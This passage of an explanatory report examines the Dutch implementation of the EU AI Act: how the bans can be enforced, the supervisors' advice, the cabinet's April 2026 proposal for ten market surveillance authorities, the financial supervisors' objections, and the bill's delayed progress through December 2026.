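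Szabó's answer applies better to private companies than to the government, although the committee had asked about AI in government. If a municipality had refused the same woman a benefit because of a score, she would normally have had to object to the decision and then appeal to an administrative court, since the civil courts generally don't review such decisions. She could still have relied on the ban, and because the municipality would have had to justify its decision, her position might have been somewhat stronger than against the letting agency.

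### Whether a supervisor can punish earlier breaches

Szabó wrote that supervisors had to wait for the implementing act before they could act, while Beljaarts said that a supervisor could if necessary enforce the bans retroactively. These statements are compatible, because a supervisor that has to wait for its powers could still use them against earlier conduct. But Beljaarts probably promised more than the law allows, at least for fines.

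The Act's chapter on penalties began to apply on 2 August 2025, six months after the bans. The Dutch statute on administrative law, the Awb, allows an administrative sanction only if a legal rule laid down both the offence and the sanction before the conduct took place. In March 2025 only the offence existed, so a fine on the letting agency for that month alone would be very hard to defend.

The position after 2 August 2025 is less clear. From then on the Act set the maximum fine for prohibited practices, so a company could know what it risked. But the Act leaves the rules on penalties to the member states, and the Netherlands had not made any. A supervisor could argue that the European text was enough to impose a fine, though the company's lawyers would dispute this.

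Breaches that continue after the Dutch law takes effect are much easier to deal with. If the agency is still scoring tenants then, the supervisor can order it to stop and fine it for what it does from that day. The supervisor can also use complaints from earlier years to decide where to look. Szabó said something close to this about earlier reports in the November budget debate.

The cabinet's draft of the implementing act, the *Uitvoeringswet verordening artificiële intelligentie*, lets supervisors fine breaches of Article 5. But neither its enforcement chapter nor its final provisions contain a rule on breaches from before the act takes effect.

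### The advice of the AP and the RDI

Szabó had written that the ministries would take into account the supervisors' advice, which they had received the day before. The AP and the RDI addressed this advice, the *3e advies toezichtsstructuur AI-verordening* (2024), dated 7 November, to Beljaarts, Szabó and Struycken. It was their third and final advice, after interim advice in November 2023 and May 2024, and other supervisors had helped write it. The council of national inspectorates and the AI chamber of the digital supervisors' cooperation platform had both approved it in October.

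The advice treated AI in regulated products separately from other uses. For products, the AP and the RDI wanted to keep the existing supervisors, so the inspectorate that already checked lifts or toys would also check the AI in them. The RDI would coordinate, supply specialist knowledge and take on systems that did not fit within one inspectorate's field.

They saw that this would not always give a clear answer. The labour inspectorate checks machines for professional use, and the food and product safety authority checks food. If the AI in a factory machine failed and the food became unsafe, it was not yet clear which of the two would be responsible.

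The AP and the RDI advised against giving every sector's inspectorate the new powers over the bans and the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as in education and recruitment. The Act requires supervision of the whole chain, from a system's developer to the organisation that uses it, and inspectorates that assess schools or employers are not set up to do this. The AP and the RDI proposed only a few market surveillance authorities: the AP itself; the RDI and the transport inspectorate ILT for infrastructure; and the financial supervisors, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB) and the Autoriteit Financiële Markten (AFM). The education, labour and health inspectorates, among others, would work with them and have a say in their priorities.

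This depended on the ministries, which alone could give the supervisors a clear legal basis for sharing information with each other and enough money and staff for the new tasks. The supervisors could not yet estimate how much money and staff they would need for regulated products, because it was unclear how many companies they would have to supervise.

From November 2024, the cabinet had a fairly complete proposal that the supervisors supported, but it took more than seventeen months to publish its own.

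### The letter of April 2026

The 2 August 2025 deadline passed without a Dutch law. On 29 September the cabinet promised to inform the Tweede Kamer once it had decided on the arrangement. By then Szabó had been out of office for almost four months, and the caretaker cabinet was a month away from elections, which may have caused further delay.

The decision came under the Jetten cabinet. Aerdts announced it on 20 April 2026 in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2026), which she also signed on behalf of six other cabinet members, including the state secretary at the Interior Ministry. The government published the draft law for a six-week online consultation.

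Szabó had presented the delay as something the cabinet had tried to prevent but could not. Aerdts instead wrote that the cabinet had chosen to design the supervision carefully and had "accepted the consequence" that the law would probably be late. Both can be true, since the cabinet could have been unable to meet the deadline and still have chosen to accept a longer delay.

According to Aerdts, the cabinet had adopted most of the supervisors' advice. It proposed ten market surveillance authorities:

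| Authority | Main tasks in the proposal |
|---|---|
| AP | Nearly all the bans, most high-risk uses in Annex III, most transparency duties |
| RDI | Critical infrastructure, radio equipment, central contact point |
| ILT (transport inspectorate) | Critical infrastructure, pleasure boats, cableways |
| AFM and DNB (financial supervisors) | Credit scoring, life and health insurance premiums, transparency at financial institutions; the AFM also some of the bans |
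| Food and product safety authority | Toys, gas appliances |
| Labour inspectorate | Lifts, pressure equipment |
| Health and youth care inspectorate | Medical devices |
| Procurator general at the Supreme Court | AI used by most courts |
| Chair of the Council of State's judicial division | AI used by that division |

The AP and the RDI had not recommended the last two authorities for Annex III. The cabinet added them because the Act does not allow supervision to affect the independence of the courts.

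The AP would supervise the largest share, including AI used by the police, in migration and in decisions on benefits, the areas members of parliament had most often asked Szabó about. Aerdts said this was because these areas did not fit well with any existing inspectorate, whereas the AP was used to working across sectors. The cabinet also wanted to prevent further fragmentation.

The draft law would separate the AP's work on AI from its work on privacy. One board member, other than the chair, would be responsible for the AI Act, and the AP could not take a decision under the Act unless that member voted for it. The staff would also be separate, except for support services. The Minister of Economic Affairs could issue policy rules on how the AP carries out its innovation and coordination tasks, but not for AI in sensitive areas such as law enforcement.

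The draft appoints the Minister of Economic Affairs as an authority and does not name the RDI, the inspectorate that works for the minister. The minister and the AP would together coordinate supervision and help the other authorities build expertise, and would have to record their arrangements in a public protocol.

The proposed implementing act would let inspectors obtain an AI system under a false identity and, with a judge's permission, enter a home without the resident's consent. Its article on fines makes no exception for public bodies, although the AI Act lets each member state decide how far to fine its own authorities. If the article stays that way, the AP could fine a ministry for a prohibited system, which Szabó could not have done under the CIO system.

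The Interior Ministry would keep one formal task, maintaining the list of authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. The government had published this list in the autumn of 2024, during Szabó's term. The authorities on it could not fill the gap in enforcement because the Act gives them no power to fine anyone for breaking the bans. It does give them access to documentation on high-risk systems, but developers did not yet have to draw up that documentation.

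### Money and the financial supervisors' objections

The letter did not say what all this would cost, which the intended authorities still had to work out. Aerdts left open whether they would get extra money or have to shift it from other tasks. She wrote that the bill could go to the Tweede Kamer only when its funding was fully covered, so this could also delay the law.

The first budget figures after the letter showed the AP's budget falling by €3.1 million between 2026 and 2027, to €56.8 million. Monterie (2026) reported the cut in September from the government's budget papers, in *Bezuiniging op AP verzwakt privacytoezicht*. The figure covers the whole organisation and does not rule out separate money for the AI Act later, but the AP would start its largest new task in years with less money than it had before.

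On 11 June 2026, the AFM judged the draft workable under certain conditions in its *Uitvoeringstoets inzake Uitvoeringswet AI-verordening* (2026), one of the compulsory feasibility tests. It had budgeted for four full-time staff but now thought this was too few, since about 6,600 licensed firms could fall under its supervision, plus some 340 banks, insurers and pension funds licensed by DNB. It expected to find the extra staff within its existing budget.

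The AFM objected to how the draft divided the work between it and DNB. The AFM supervises how financial firms treat their customers, while DNB supervises whether the firms are financially sound. The AFM wanted both to supervise the bans and the high-risk rules, each from its own perspective. It also objected that the draft gave it no power to publish warnings and sanctions, so it could fine a firm for manipulating customers but could not tell the public.

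It was not yet clear which supervisor would enforce which ban. Aerdts had written that the AFM would supervise only the bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people, and the AP all the others. But the AFM's list of its future tasks also included social scoring and crime prediction by financial firms. The draft law names the AP, the AFM and DNB for all the bans and leaves the exact division to a later ministerial regulation. A person unlawfully scored by a bank could not have worked out from these documents where to complain.

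### Parliament's questions

Five parties responded to Aerdts's letter in the Tweede Kamer's *Inbreng verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026), which contains their questions but no replies from her. They were much more worried about the delay, the money and the number of supervisors than about the choice of the AP.

The VVD asked whether the European Commission might start an infringement procedure against the Netherlands, and whether other countries were late too. It also thought Aerdts had explained how the cabinet would spread supervision over ten authorities, but not why. PRO, a left-wing party, saw a pattern of late digital laws and asked what "accepted the consequence" meant. It also asked where the cabinet had departed from the supervisors' advice, and whether "fully covered" meant the supervisors would get all the money they needed. The Christian democratic CDA doubted whether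 the AP could manage such a broad task.

The right-wing party JA21 asked which powers supervisors could and could not use until the law took effect. Much of the answer was already in Aerdts's letter. Supervisors could not yet use any power that depended on the implementing act, but they could use the powers they had under other laws. For instance, the consumer authority could act against algorithms that mislead customers, and the AP could act against unlawful use of personal data.

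PRO's example of the gap was less convincing. It said that the Act prohibits untargeted scraping of facial images and that Meta was doing this on a large scale, citing a 2024 newspaper report about the company's use of its users' photos and posts for AI. But the ban covers only scraping to build or expand facial recognition databases. Training a general AI model on users' photos does not fall under this ban merely because the photos show faces. It may well break privacy law, which the AP could already enforce together with its European counterparts.

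### How far the bill had come by December 2026

After the consultation, the bill still had to go to the council of ministers, then to the Council of State, which advises on all government bills, and then to the Tweede Kamer and the Senate. In a note accompanying the April letter, officials of the Directoraat-generaal Economie en Digitalisering at Economic Affairs wrote that they expected to present the bill to the council of ministers "around the summer". They also told Aerdts that a law implementing European rules did not require a public consultation, but that they considered one desirable because of the public interest in AI. The consultation probably added little delay, since the compulsory tests ran alongside it.

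The government does not appear to have submitted the bill to the Tweede Kamer by early December 2026. It is unclear whether the bill had reached the Council of State by then. No advice from the Council had been published, but its advice normally becomes public only when the government submits the bill.

The same ministry worked faster on another European law, the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products and dates from October 2024, four months after the AI Act. The Council of State (Raad van State, 2025) gave its advice on the Dutch implementing act for that law on 22 October 2025, six months before the consultation on the AI bill began. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the AI Act affects many more sectors and supervisors. Szabó gave this explanation in 2024, and it remains the best one for part of the delay, but it hardly accounts for the seventeen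 months after the supervisors had agreed among themselves.

Meanwhile, more rules had taken effect without a Dutch supervisor. *Wat je moet weten van de AI Act en de nieuwe transparantie-eisen* (Monterie, 2026) reported that on 2 August 2026 the transparency duties began to apply and the Commission started to enforce the rules it supervises itself. Since that day, a Dutch company that passes off its chatbot as a human has been breaking the Act, but the AP cannot yet fine it.

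The draft law still has a placeholder for its date of entry into force. Both houses have to approve it, so it can hardly take effect before some time in 2027. That could still be early enough for the main high-risk rules, which the omnibus has postponed to December 2027. For the bans, the law would come at least two years after Szabó's answer.
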